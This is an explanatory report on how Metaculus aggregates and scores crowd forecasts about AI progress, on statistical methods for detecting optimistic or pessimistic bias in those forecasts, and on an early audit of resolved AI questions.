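# Metaculus AI forecasts and the evidence on optimistic bias in crowd predictions of advanced AI

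## How Metaculus produces a crowd forecast about AI

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people assign probabilities to future events, and software combines their answers into one crowd forecast. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it in 2015, and it operates as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a public purpose. Its questions cover subjects such as epidemics, wars and elections, and artificial intelligence is one of its main subjects. *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus' overview of the site, lists the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) among its most-cited questions. AGI means, roughly, a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. If the crowd habitually expects AI progress too early or too late, people who cite its AGI date will repeat the error.

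Anyone can sign up. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* puts the total at more than 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions. Metaculus (2025) reported over 17,000 registrations from more than 100 countries for a single contest with the investment firm Bridgewater. The crowd on any one question is much smaller. About 1,900 people have forecast the date of general AI, but when Metaculus listed its AI questions in June 2026, only nine had forecast whether the two biggest AI labs would together pass $1 trillion in annualised revenue in 2030. The users are also not a random sample of the public. Metaculus lists effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, among its focus areas, and Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

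Metaculus also pays a small group of Pro Forecasters, whom it recruits mainly for their track records on the site. They resemble superforecasters, whom researchers or companies have selected for accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research.

The AGI date appeals to people partly because it is a single, continually updated number from forecasters who track their accuracy. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and the columnist Matthew Yglesias have all cited forecasts from the site. Metaculus also points to its general record, in which events that the crowd rates 70% likely happen roughly 70% of the time. But that record pools every subject, and a crowd can be well calibrated overall while being biased in one direction on AI.

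### From draft to ruling

The Metaculus question *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) shows the whole process. Users had to forecast the top score on the AI contest's public leaderboard on 31 August 2025. The contest used ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models) made up of abstract reasoning puzzles. Another forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, noted in *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) that humans had collectively scored 100% on such puzzles, while AI systems had scored far lower.

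Staff write many of the questions, and any logged-in user can propose others, which moderators select and edit. Metaculus decides the answer using the question's resolution criteria, which it compares to a legal contract, and ignores the background text. The site hides the crowd's forecast for a while after a question opens so that the first few guesses do not anchor the rest, and users can change their answers until it closes. The ARC question named a leaderboard and a date, which left little room for dispute. It opened on 26 May 2025 and closed on 1 August with 124 forecasters. Their combined median was a score of 23.95, with the middle half of the probability between 21.96 and 26.68. Metaculus resolved the question on 1 September, the day after the leaderboard date.

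Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, which means ruling on what happened. They mark a question Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, and since April 2023 they have been able to mark it Annulled if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. A question on when a fusion reactor would "reach ignition" failed because its author had not specified what ignition meant. Terms like "general intelligence" can cause the same problem. Metaculus doesn't score forecasts on Ambiguous or Annulled questions, so they are missing from any accuracy record.

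### Three kinds of question

Most AI questions on the site take one of three forms. (It also offers multiple choice.)

On a yes-or-no question, each forecaster gives one probability. For example, 121 forecasters answered "Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?", which Metaculus resolved No.

On a numeric question, a forecaster spreads probability over a range of values by shaping a curve with up to five humps. In autumn 2026, Metaculus was asking forecasters to predict the highest score any AI system would reach on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027. The 755 forecasters had a median of 96.5, with the middle half of their probability between 94.4 and 98.3.

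A date question works the same way, except that forecasters predict a date instead of a number. The best-known one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), asks for the day someone announces a system that passes a list of tests. It opened on 23 August 2020 and will close in December 2199 unless it is settled earlier. In November 2026, Metaculus showed a current estimate of 15 April 2030.

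A crowd forecast depends partly on whether the question's range has open or closed ends. The ARC contest question had an open upper end at 30, and the crowd put 8.7% of its probability above that. When an end is closed, forecasters can't put any probability beyond it. Peter Mühlbacher and colleagues at Metaculus note that all the older questions had closed ends. On older date questions, even a forecaster who thought the event would never happen had to place it before the last date in the range, which makes a crowd look more optimistic about speed than its members were.

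### How the site combines the answers

The main crowd forecast is the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus keeps only each user's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest to newest. The nth forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n.

Suppose five people have answered a yes-or-no question. In this invented case the forecasts happen to rise from the oldest to the newest.

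| Forecast (oldest first) | Weight, e^√n | Share of all weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.72 | 9% | 9% |
| 25% | 4.11 | 14% | 23% |
| 30% | 5.65 | 19% | 43% |
| 40% | 7.39 | 25% | 68% |
| 45% | 9.36 | 32% | 100% |

An ordinary median would be the middle answer, 30%. The weighted median is 40%, the answer at which the running total of the weights first passes half. If the newest forecaster moves from 45% to 99%, the community prediction stays at 40%, because that person was already above the median and how far above doesn't affect it. A weighted average would rise from about 36% to 53%. If the same person instead dropped to 1%, below the median, the community prediction would fall to 25%.

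That last effect shrinks as the crowd grows. With 1,900 standing forecasts, the newest carries about 1.2% of the weight, so a few extreme users can barely move the crowd forecast. On numeric and date questions, the site combines each forecaster's full probability distribution using the same weights, and the headline figure is the median of the result.

The formula offers much less protection against a change of mood that many forecasters share. Among 1,900 forecasts, the latest 60 or so carry half the weight, so the AGI date is much closer to the view of the last few dozen people to forecast than one would expect from the large number of forecasters. Older forecasts lose weight but can still count for years. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it, which is nearly 18 years on a question open for 179 years.

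Metaculus says the method works well because individual biases balance out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". A median cannot remove an error that most users share, which would include any common bias about AI progress.

The community prediction excludes bots by default. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, including in the Metaculus Cup, so excluding them matters more than it used to. The community prediction is in effect a record of what people expect, though they can consult an AI before forecasting.

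Older studies often use a second aggregate, the Metaculus prediction. It gave more weight to users with better past performance and extremised the result, meaning that it moved the probability further from 50%, say from 70% to 78%. The reasoning was that a crowd's combined forecast tends to be too close to 50%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes the algorithm as proprietary, so outsiders could not rebuild it. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), a comparison of exchange-rate forecasts, used this aggregate as the crowd's forecast.

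Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, though its history is still visible. Its more complex method improved accuracy only slightly across the site as a whole. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the community prediction. Anyone comparing an early audit with a recent one still has to check which of the two forecasts each auditor scored.

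### What forecasters get out of it

Metaculus users state probabilities without staking anything, so the site is not a prediction market, though news stories sometimes call it one. In a market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Gaia Dempsey, while chief executive of Metaculus, argued that the lack of stakes is a virtue because large stakes tempt traders to manipulate the outcome. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a comment complaining that users cannot size their bets, so an expert counts for no more than someone bluffing. Both points about the lack of stakes seem right to me as far as they go.

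Metaculus rewards users with scores, yearly leaderboards, medals and, in some tournaments, cash prizes. Under the rules in its *Scores FAQ*, users score best on average by reporting what they really believe. Tournaments divide prize money in proportion to the square of each user's total Peer score, which measures how far the user beat the other forecasters.

Two features of the rewards matter for AI forecasts. The first is that they can encourage copying. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* includes an estimate by one co-author, a top-50 forecaster, that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community median every time. Copied forecasts raise the number of forecasters without adding information, and they help an existing bias persist. Metaculus has since replaced the points system behind that estimate, and many tournament questions now hide the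 crowd forecast for a long opening period.

The second is how far away a question's scheduled end is. Metaculus averages a user's score over the whole scheduled life of a question and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. If the general AI question resolved in 2030, its forecasters would have earned scores for under ten of its 179 years, or about a twentieth of the full amount. The scoring therefore gives very little reward for accuracy on the site's most famous AI forecast, though pride and curiosity may make up for that.

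### Three meanings of "optimistic"

Writers on AI forecasts use "optimistic" in at least three ways, and a crowd can be optimistic in one and not in the others.

"Optimistic" most often refers to the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, applies the word to AI company leaders who predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Pro Forecasters made the opposite error when they gave a 0.7% chance that one of Metaculus's own bots would finish in the top 100 of a forecasting contest in early 2025. Metaculus records that one did. This single miss doesn't establish a habit of underestimating progress, because events correctly given a 0.7% chance still happen about once in 140 times.

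Optimism can also mean expecting good results. One Metaculus series covers the world five years after AGI, and in autumn 2026 the 168 forecasters on its human extinction question put the chance at 1%. That forecast is optimistic about AGI's consequences but compatible with any arrival date, and many people who expect AGI soon also dread it.

Forecasters also tend to expect that whatever a question describes will happen. Question writers tend to choose striking events that people are already discussing, and many of these never happen. In June 2026 the Metaculus crowd gave an 85% chance that the United States would pass a law on cybersecurity around AI models before 2030. If that proves too high, the crowd will have misjudged Congress, and the error won't be evidence of how fast it thinks AI is moving. But on a question about whether AI will reach a milestone by a deadline, the same tendency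 to lean towards Yes looks just like a belief in fast progress.

From here on, "optimistic" describes a forecast of faster AI progress than actually occurs, whether or not the progress is welcome. This report mostly uses the plainer terms "overestimated progress" and "underestimated progress" instead.

Mühlbacher and colleagues at Metaculus include questions on model capabilities, lab funding, legislation, export bans, hardware and the popularity of research fields among "AI questions", and they warn that a good record across all of these does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one. A crowd might underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate progress in robotics, or forecast the next six months well and the next ten years badly. The evidence therefore has to show whether the crowd's errors fall mainly on one side, for which kinds of AI outcome, and how far ahead.

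## How directional bias is measured

Forecasts can be wrong in several ways, and a bias towards fast or slow progress is only one of them. A hypothetical set of 20 questions illustrates the difference. Each is about whether AI will reach a particular milestone by the end of the year. AI reaches eight of the ten milestones that look likely and two of the ten that look unlikely. Five people forecast all 20, each giving one probability to all the likely milestones and another to all the unlikely ones.

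| Forecaster | Likely milestones (80% happened) | Unlikely milestones (20% happened) | Sum of probabilities (10 events happened) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 50% | 10 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 10 | 0.16 |
| Carl | 95% | 5% | 10 | 0.1825 |
| Dora | 95% | 35% | 13 | 0.1825 |
| Emil | 65% | 5% | 7 | 0.1825 |

Ben has none of the faults. His probabilities match the frequencies, so he is calibrated. Anna is calibrated too, because half of what she rated at 50% happened, but her forecasts don't separate the likely milestones from the unlikely ones, which makes them less accurate. Carl is overconfident because he said 95% where the frequency was 80%, and 5% where it was 20%. These errors cancel out, so his probabilities still add up to ten events. Dora overestimated progress by putting every forecast 15 points too high, and Emil underestimated it by the same amount.

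Directional bias is one kind of miscalibration, and an especially common one according to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), a guide to software for scoring forecasts. A crowd can also be miscalibrated without leaning in either direction, as Carl is. Medical researchers distinguish directional bias from overly extreme predictions when they check tools that predict surgical risk. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of such tools, explains that researchers detect a lean by comparing the average predicted risk with the overall rate of complications. To detect predictions that are too extreme, they use the calibration slope, which falls below 1 for a forecaster like Carl.

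A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners win rather than 10%, but gets a better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099. Neither forecaster is too high or too low overall, since each set of probabilities adds up to about one and one cardinal becomes pope.

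### Why accuracy scores hide the direction

The Brier score on a yes-or-no question is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Carl, Dora and Emil all score 0.1825, although one has no lean and the other two lean in opposite directions.

The reason is in the algebra. Suppose an event has a true chance q and a forecaster says f. The forecaster scores (1 − f)² with probability q and f² with probability 1 − q, so the average score is

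q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The first term on the right is the part of the score that nobody can avoid without knowing more. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, call the second term the excess Brier score. Because this term is a square, it adds 0.0225 whether a forecast is 15 points too high or too low. A 15-point lean on every question would badly mislead anyone planning around the forecasts, yet it raises the score only from 0.16 to 0.1825.

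Lee and colleagues can calculate the excess because they test AI models on simulated worlds, which they replay 1,000 times from the same starting point to measure how often an event occurs. Real history happens only once, so an auditor of Metaculus can't measure an event's true probability, q, in this way.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster has zero excess and an expected Brier score equal to the mean of p(1 − p) over the questions. This score is 0.25 for events at 50%, 0.21 at 70%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0475 at 95%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore scores poorly on hard questions, where the probability is near 50%. Peter Mühlbacher and colleagues at Metaculus used this argument against critics who called the crowd's score of 0.207 on AI questions close to chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected score is worse than 0.207 on any question with a probability between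 about 30% and 70%.

The mix of questions can also affect which forecaster looks more skilled. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125 overall. Another, who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips, scores about 0.1. The Brier score favours the second, even though foreseeing every rare event might be worth far more. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the organisers of ForecastBench, a benchmark that ranks AI forecasters, estimate each question's difficulty from the results of all the methods on it and subtract that estimate from each score. This makes the scores fairer, but they still don't show whether forecasts tend to be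 too high or too low.

A good Brier score doesn't rule out overconfidence. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that forecasters who are good at distinguishing questions that resolve Yes from those that resolve No can score well even if their probabilities are too extreme. In its example, an overconfident forecaster, Carl, scores much better than Anna, who is calibrated.

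The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. On yes-or-no questions, a perfect score is 0 and all others are negative. Metaculus gives the example of someone deciding between 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, the scores are −0.01 and −0.001, a trivial difference, but if it doesn't, they are −4.6 and −6.9. The log score penalizes overconfidence far more than the Brier score does, so switching between them can reverse a ranking of forecasters.

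On a numeric question, the log score depends only on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. Bosse and colleagues give the example of two people who both forecast a 35% chance that a football match will have two goals. If it does, they get the same log score, even if one of them had put most of the remaining probability on very different results. Metaculus adds a thin, even layer of probability to every curve so that no score can become extremely bad.

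The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole curve. Write F(x) for the probability that a forecaster puts at or below a value x. For any threshold x, F(x) is a yes-or-no forecast that the outcome will be at or below x, and it has a Brier score. The CRPS averages those Brier scores over every threshold in the question's range. If the range runs from 0 to 1, as it does after Metaculus staff rescale it, the formula is

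CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx,

where the term 1{…} is 1 when the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

CRPS scores alone do not show whether AI progressed faster or slower than forecasters expected. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, a forecaster who is certain of 60 gets a CRPS of 0.20 if the best AI scores 80, because the forecast is wrong for every threshold between 60 and 80, a fifth of the range. A forecaster who is certain of 100 also gets 0.20. One who spreads probability evenly from 0 to 100 gets about 0.173 whether the best AI scores 80 or 20. The CRPS also depends on how wide a range the question writer chose, since the same 20-point miss gives a CRPS of only 0.10 on a range of 200 points.

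The weighted interval score, a relative of the CRPS that epidemiologists often use, comes closer to showing direction because it splits into penalties for wide ranges, overprediction and underprediction. But Bosse and colleagues warn against inferring bias directly from these penalties, because even a well-calibrated forecaster can have a larger penalty for overprediction than for underprediction, or the reverse.

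### Counting events on yes-or-no questions

An auditor has to keep the sign of each error to measure the direction of bias. Kohn (2020) does this with the mean error, the average of forecast minus outcome, in *Supplements EBD-2 pp. 147-149*, a teaching note on medical predictions. A 20% forecast has an error of +0.2 if the event doesn't happen and −0.8 if it does. Adding up the errors gives the sum of the probabilities minus the number of events that happened. If Yes always means faster progress, a positive total means the crowd overestimated progress.

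Even if a forecaster's probabilities are all correct, the number of events that occur will rarely equal the expected number, which is the sum of those probabilities. The auditor therefore needs to know how large a gap chance can produce. If the events are independent, the number that occur follows a Poisson binomial distribution, whose variance is the sum of p(1 − p), where p is each event's probability.

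Suppose the crowd gives ten invented AI milestones chances of 90%, 80%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 40% and 30%. The probabilities add up to 6. The variance is 2.04, so the standard deviation is about 1.43 events. (Dividing 2.04 by ten gives 0.204, the Brier score that a calibrated crowd should expect on these questions.) If the forecasts are right and the questions are independent, the chances are:

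| Milestones that happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% |
| 5 | 21.3% |
| 6 | 27.4% |
| 7 | 22.3% |
| 8 | 11.1% |
| 9 or 10 | 3.4% |

Now suppose that three milestones happen. If the crowd were calibrated, the chance of three or fewer would be only 4.0%, which looks like evidence that it overestimated progress. An auditor testing for errors in either direction should add the chance of nine or more, which brings the figure to 7.3%. With only ten questions, a single disputed ruling can also decide whether the crowd seems biased. If an administrator had resolved one doubtful question as Yes instead of No, the count would have been four, and a calibrated crowd would see four or fewer 14.5% of the time.

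A crowd may predict more events than occur because it leans towards Yes in general or because it believes in fast AI progress. An auditor can separate the two by looking at questions where Yes means slow progress ("Will the record still stand in December?") or by checking whether the same crowd also predicts too many events on questions unrelated to AI.

### Outcome percentiles on numeric questions

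A numeric question provides more information because the forecaster gives a whole probability curve. The outcome percentile, F(x), is the share of the forecast's probability that lay below the true value x. Statisticians call it the probability integral transform, or PIT. If a crowd put three-quarters of its probability below a benchmark score of 70 and the best system scored 70, the outcome percentile is 0.75. When every scale is set so that higher means faster progress, a percentile above 0.5 means that AI progressed faster than the crowd's median forecast.

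If forecasts are well calibrated, outcomes fall below the forecasters' 10th percentile 10% of the time, below their 30th percentile 30% of the time, and so on. The percentiles at which outcomes fall are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) states that any ideal forecaster meets this requirement, whatever the subject. Using percentiles lets an auditor pool questions about chip prices, benchmark scores and company revenue without converting units.

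A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12, so the average of n independent percentiles has a standard error of 1/√(12n). For 20 questions, that is 0.065. If their mean percentile is 0.65, it is 0.15 above the unbiased value, or 2.3 standard errors. An unbiased crowd would be at least that far off, in either direction, about 2% of the time. Such a result would suggest that the crowd underestimated progress.

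A mean percentile of 0.65 is a fairly large lean. If the forecasts are bell curves of the right width, outcomes were on average about half a standard deviation above what the crowd expected. Bosse and colleagues use a bias measure that runs from −1 to 1, on which a mean percentile of 0.65 becomes −0.3, negative because the forecasts were too low. Detecting smaller leans takes much more data. An auditor would need about 130 independent questions for a 50% chance of detecting a true mean of 0.55 at the usual 5% significance level.

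Auditors often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the share of percentiles that fall below each level and the share that would fall there if they were evenly spread. Prieto (2023) used it on forecasts of AI progress in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The test can detect any departure from evenness, including overconfidence, but it is less sensitive than the mean to a simple lean. With 20 questions, the gap has to reach about 0.29 to be significant at the 5% level. The half-standard-deviation lean above corresponds to a true gap of only about 0.21, so the test could easily miss it. A finding of "no significant bias" in a small sample may therefore be due only to the sample's size.

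### What the percentiles look like

A histogram of the percentiles often shows more than a test does. The table sorts 20 invented percentiles into four equal bins. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, advises choosing the number of bins carefully when there are few forecasts. Four bins is about the most that 20 questions can support.

| Crowd | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | Approximate mean |
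|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Underestimated progress | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.65 |
| Overestimated progress | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Overconfident, no lean | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Underconfident, no lean | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Two opposite leans | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.50 |

Directional bias makes the histogram slope, with the tallest bars on the right when the crowd underestimated progress. Overconfidence makes it U-shaped, because the forecast ranges are too narrow and outcomes often land near the edges or outside them, about equally often on each side. Ranges that are too wide produce a hump in the middle.

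The last row combines ten questions on which the crowd underestimated progress, with 1, 1, 3 and 5 in the four bins, and ten on which it overestimated progress, with 5, 3, 1 and 1. Each group is clearly skewed, but the combined counts are almost even, so neither the mean nor the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would show a bias. Prieto's pooled percentiles were consistent with an even spread, although different kinds of question were skewed in opposite directions.

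Opposite biases can cancel almost perfectly. Gneiting and colleagues give an example, taken from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, of a chief forecaster who hands each job at random to one of three students. One student always forecasts half a standard deviation too high, one forecasts half a standard deviation too low, and one gives ranges that are too wide. All the forecasts are wrong, yet over 10,000 simulated outcomes the percentiles look evenly spread, and in theory the share below any level is never off by more than about 0.003. So although good forecasts must produce a flat histogram, a flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, Hamill also warns that a U shape can come from opposite biases under different conditions as well as from ranges that are too narrow. An auditor who sees a U should therefore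 split the questions by type before blaming overconfidence.

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated range, also needs careful interpretation. In a simulated strategy game, Lee and colleagues found that ranges meant to hold 90% of outcomes held between 22% and 77%, depending on the AI model. They point out that the ranges could have been too narrow or in the wrong place. Counting how often outcomes exceed a given percentile helps to distinguish the two. At the longest horizon, 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, compared with 25% for a calibrated forecaster. If the ranges had been narrow but correctly centred, fewer than half of the outcomes would have exceeded that percentile, so the models were forecasting too low.

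### When questions share their surprises

AI questions are rarely independent, though every calculation so far has treated them as if they were. One strong new model can break records in mathematics, coding and reasoning in the same month, and a crowd that didn't expect the model will be wrong about all three. Paleka and colleagues give an example from politics. A forecaster in September 2024 who assumed a winner of the US presidential election could have scored very well or very badly on dozens of questions about 2025, depending on whether that guess was right.

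The effect on the standard error follows from a standard formula. Let each percentile have variance σ², and let r be the average correlation between pairs of them. The variance of their sum is nσ² for the individual questions plus n(n − 1)rσ² for the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The factor in brackets is the inflation. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information. For the 20 questions with a mean percentile of 0.65:

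| Average correlation r | Variance inflated by | Standard error | Size of the 0.15 lean, in standard errors | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.065 | 2.3 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 1.4 | 0.076 | 2.0 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.110 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.141 | 1.1 | 4 |

A correlation r between questions slightly above 0.02 is enough to make the result no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Collecting more questions of the same kind doesn't help much, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r. At r = 0.2, a thousand questions provide less information than five independent ones.

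Correlation between questions weakens the yes-or-no test in roughly the same way. With ten questions and an average correlation of 0.1, the variance of the number of events nearly doubles, from 2.04 to about 3.9. The probability of three or fewer events then rises from 4% to roughly 10%.

Nobody knows r for AI questions, because estimating it would take many separate periods of AI progress and Metaculus has existed only since 2015. Economists who forecast the same quantity every quarter can at least check whether one quarter's percentile predicts the next, and *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) tests for this separately from evenness. A batch of 20 different AI questions has no such natural sequence. For this reason, Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of evenness in most applied work. When comparing forecasters, they suggest first averaging over groups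 of forecasts that may share errors, such as all those from one date, which leaves fewer but more independent data points.

Question writers can reduce the problem in advance. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing questions whose outcomes are as uncorrelated as possible, so that one lucky guess doesn't raise a forecaster's score on many questions. In its tournaments, Metaculus gives less weight to questions it considers highly correlated with others.

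A crowd with a mean percentile of 0.65 expected too little on average across those 20 questions, even if the questions are correlated. But correlation makes it harder to infer that the crowd tends to expect too little, because it may have missed a single large development that affected all 20 questions.

### Choices that can change the answer

Two competent analysts can take the same Metaculus data and reach different conclusions, because they have to make several decisions before any arithmetic starts.

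The measured bias depends on when the forecast is sampled. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and asks whether a lab will release a certain model. The crowd says 70% for the first 40 days, then 10% for the remaining 60 as the deadline approaches with no sign of a release. The lab doesn't release it. Sampling the forecast a quarter of the way through gives an error of +0.70, averaging over the question's lifetime gives +0.34, and sampling at closing gives +0.10. The early sample measures foresight, while the closing sample may measure little more than whether forecasters kept up with the news. Prieto used the forecast at closing, but an earlier audit of Metaculus's AI questions used the forecast a quarter of the way through, so their results aren't directly comparable.

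An analyst who samples forecasts "a quarter of the way through" each question also has to choose an end date. If the analyst uses the actual resolution date, a question that resolved Yes early gives an earlier forecast than an identical question that ran to its deadline, so the sampling date depends on knowledge that no forecaster had. Using the scheduled closing date avoids this, though some questions will already have resolved by the sampling date and drop out.

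The analyst also has to decide which direction on each question means faster AI progress. On most benchmarks a higher score means better AI, but on some a lower one does, such as perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Prieto reversed the scales of such questions before pooling them. If an analyst forgot to do so for half of a set with a mean percentile of 0.65, that half would average 0.35, and the whole set would average about 0.5 and appear unbiased.

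Some questions have no obvious direction. A rise in graphics card prices might mean that chipmakers are failing to deliver cheaper computing power, or that AI companies are buying more cards. A count of new papers on a technique may fall because researchers have moved on to a better one. In a small sample, the choice of direction for a few questions can change the result substantially. Reversing one question with a percentile of 0.9 changes that percentile to 0.1 and lowers the mean of 20 questions by 0.04. Two such reversals lower a mean of 0.65 to 0.57, which is about one standard error from no bias. An analyst who chooses the directions after seeing the outcomes can produce almost any result, even unintentionally.

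The choice of questions matters at least as much. Metaculus gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve Yes on any day but No only in 2030. An audit in 2027 of all resolved questions of this type would find only Yes answers, which would make the crowd's forecasts look too low. Other questions can make forecasts look too high. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, which could have resolved only No by 2025 because she would have turned 100 in 2026. They found that questions that had resolved early made up at least 3.8% of one data set for testing AI forecasters and at least 10% of another. They propose including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the audit. The problem is severe for questions about when something will happen, where it is known as censoring,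 because the slowest events are missing from the record.

Even without that distortion, a crowd's forecasts can be too high on one kind of question and too low on another. In their strategy game, Lee and colleagues asked 24 AI models about 750 events with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, and every model's forecasts were too low on average. On 300 rare events from the same game, with an average true probability of 2%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. The direction of the measured bias therefore depended on which set of events was used. On Metaculus, the people who write the questions determine the mix of unlikely events and events with probabilities near 50%.

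Splitting the questions into categories reveals biases that cancel out when the questions are pooled, but it also raises the chance of a false positive. An analyst who tests four independent categories at the 5% level has a 19% chance of finding at least one statistically significant bias in a crowd that has none. The safest course is to fix the categories and the coding before testing, then check any apparent bias against questions that resolve later.

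## The first audits of resolved Metaculus AI questions

In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, published an analysis of whether the Metaculus crowd had expected AI to progress faster than it did. Dillon collected 259 questions, 169 from the site's category for AI and machine learning and 90 from a separate AI subdomain. The analysis compared forecasts with outcomes for only 64 of them, of which 41 were yes-or-no questions, 16 were numeric and 7 were about dates. Most of the date questions were still open, so the few resolved ones are a poor guide. Prieto describes the result as weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards predicting faster progress.

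For each question, Dillon took the community prediction a quarter of the way through the question's life, before the answer became obvious. But few people had answered by then. The median question had 39 predictions on the main site and only 12 on the subdomain.

### Eleven events where the crowd expected seventeen

The 41 yes-or-no questions were about whether some AI development would occur by a given date. Dillon left out four others that had little to do with the speed of progress, such as whether a particular bot would win a tournament. Dillon reversed the forecast when Yes meant that something would not happen. All the horizons were under a year, with a median of 77 days, so the test covers near-term developments and not the arrival of general AI.

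The crowd's probabilities added up to 17.48 events, and 11 happened. The average forecast was therefore about 43%, while about 27% of the events happened. The forecasts erred towards faster progress by 16 points, about the same as Dora's in the invented example. Using the Poisson binomial distribution, Dillon calculated that if the crowd were calibrated, 11 or fewer events would happen 2.48% of the time. Counting equally large errors in the other direction roughly doubles that, to 5%.

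Dillon then repeated the calculation for a more sceptical crowd, using the 25th percentile of users' forecasts on each question. Even these forecasts add up to 13.65 events, more than occurred, though chance would produce a shortfall that large about a quarter of the time.

The 2.48% assumes that the questions were independent, and Dillon warned that they probably weren't. A bell curve reproduces the figure if the standard deviation is about 3 events. An average correlation r between the 41 outcomes multiplies the variance by 1 + 40r, which gives the following:

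| Average correlation r | Standard deviation, in events | Chance of 11 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.5% |
| 0.02 | 4.1 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 5.3 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 9.1 | 26% |

If the correlation between questions is 0.1, the 41 carry about as much information as eight independent ones, and a calibrated crowd would have a shortfall this large about one time in five. The 95% range for the lean is 1 to 30 points if the questions were independent, and −17 to 48 points at a correlation of 0.1. Nobody knows the true correlation. Some of the misses Dillon describes had causes specific to one question, which suggests a low correlation, but many of the questions were open at the same time, which could raise it.

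Those misses also reveal little about what AI could do. On one question, a system had met the technical requirements, but nobody had submitted the work to a journal, as the resolution criteria demanded. On another, performance on a task had barely improved, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it. If one more of the 41 answers had been Yes, the chance of so few Yes answers would have been about 5%, even if the questions were independent. With two more, it would have been about 10%.

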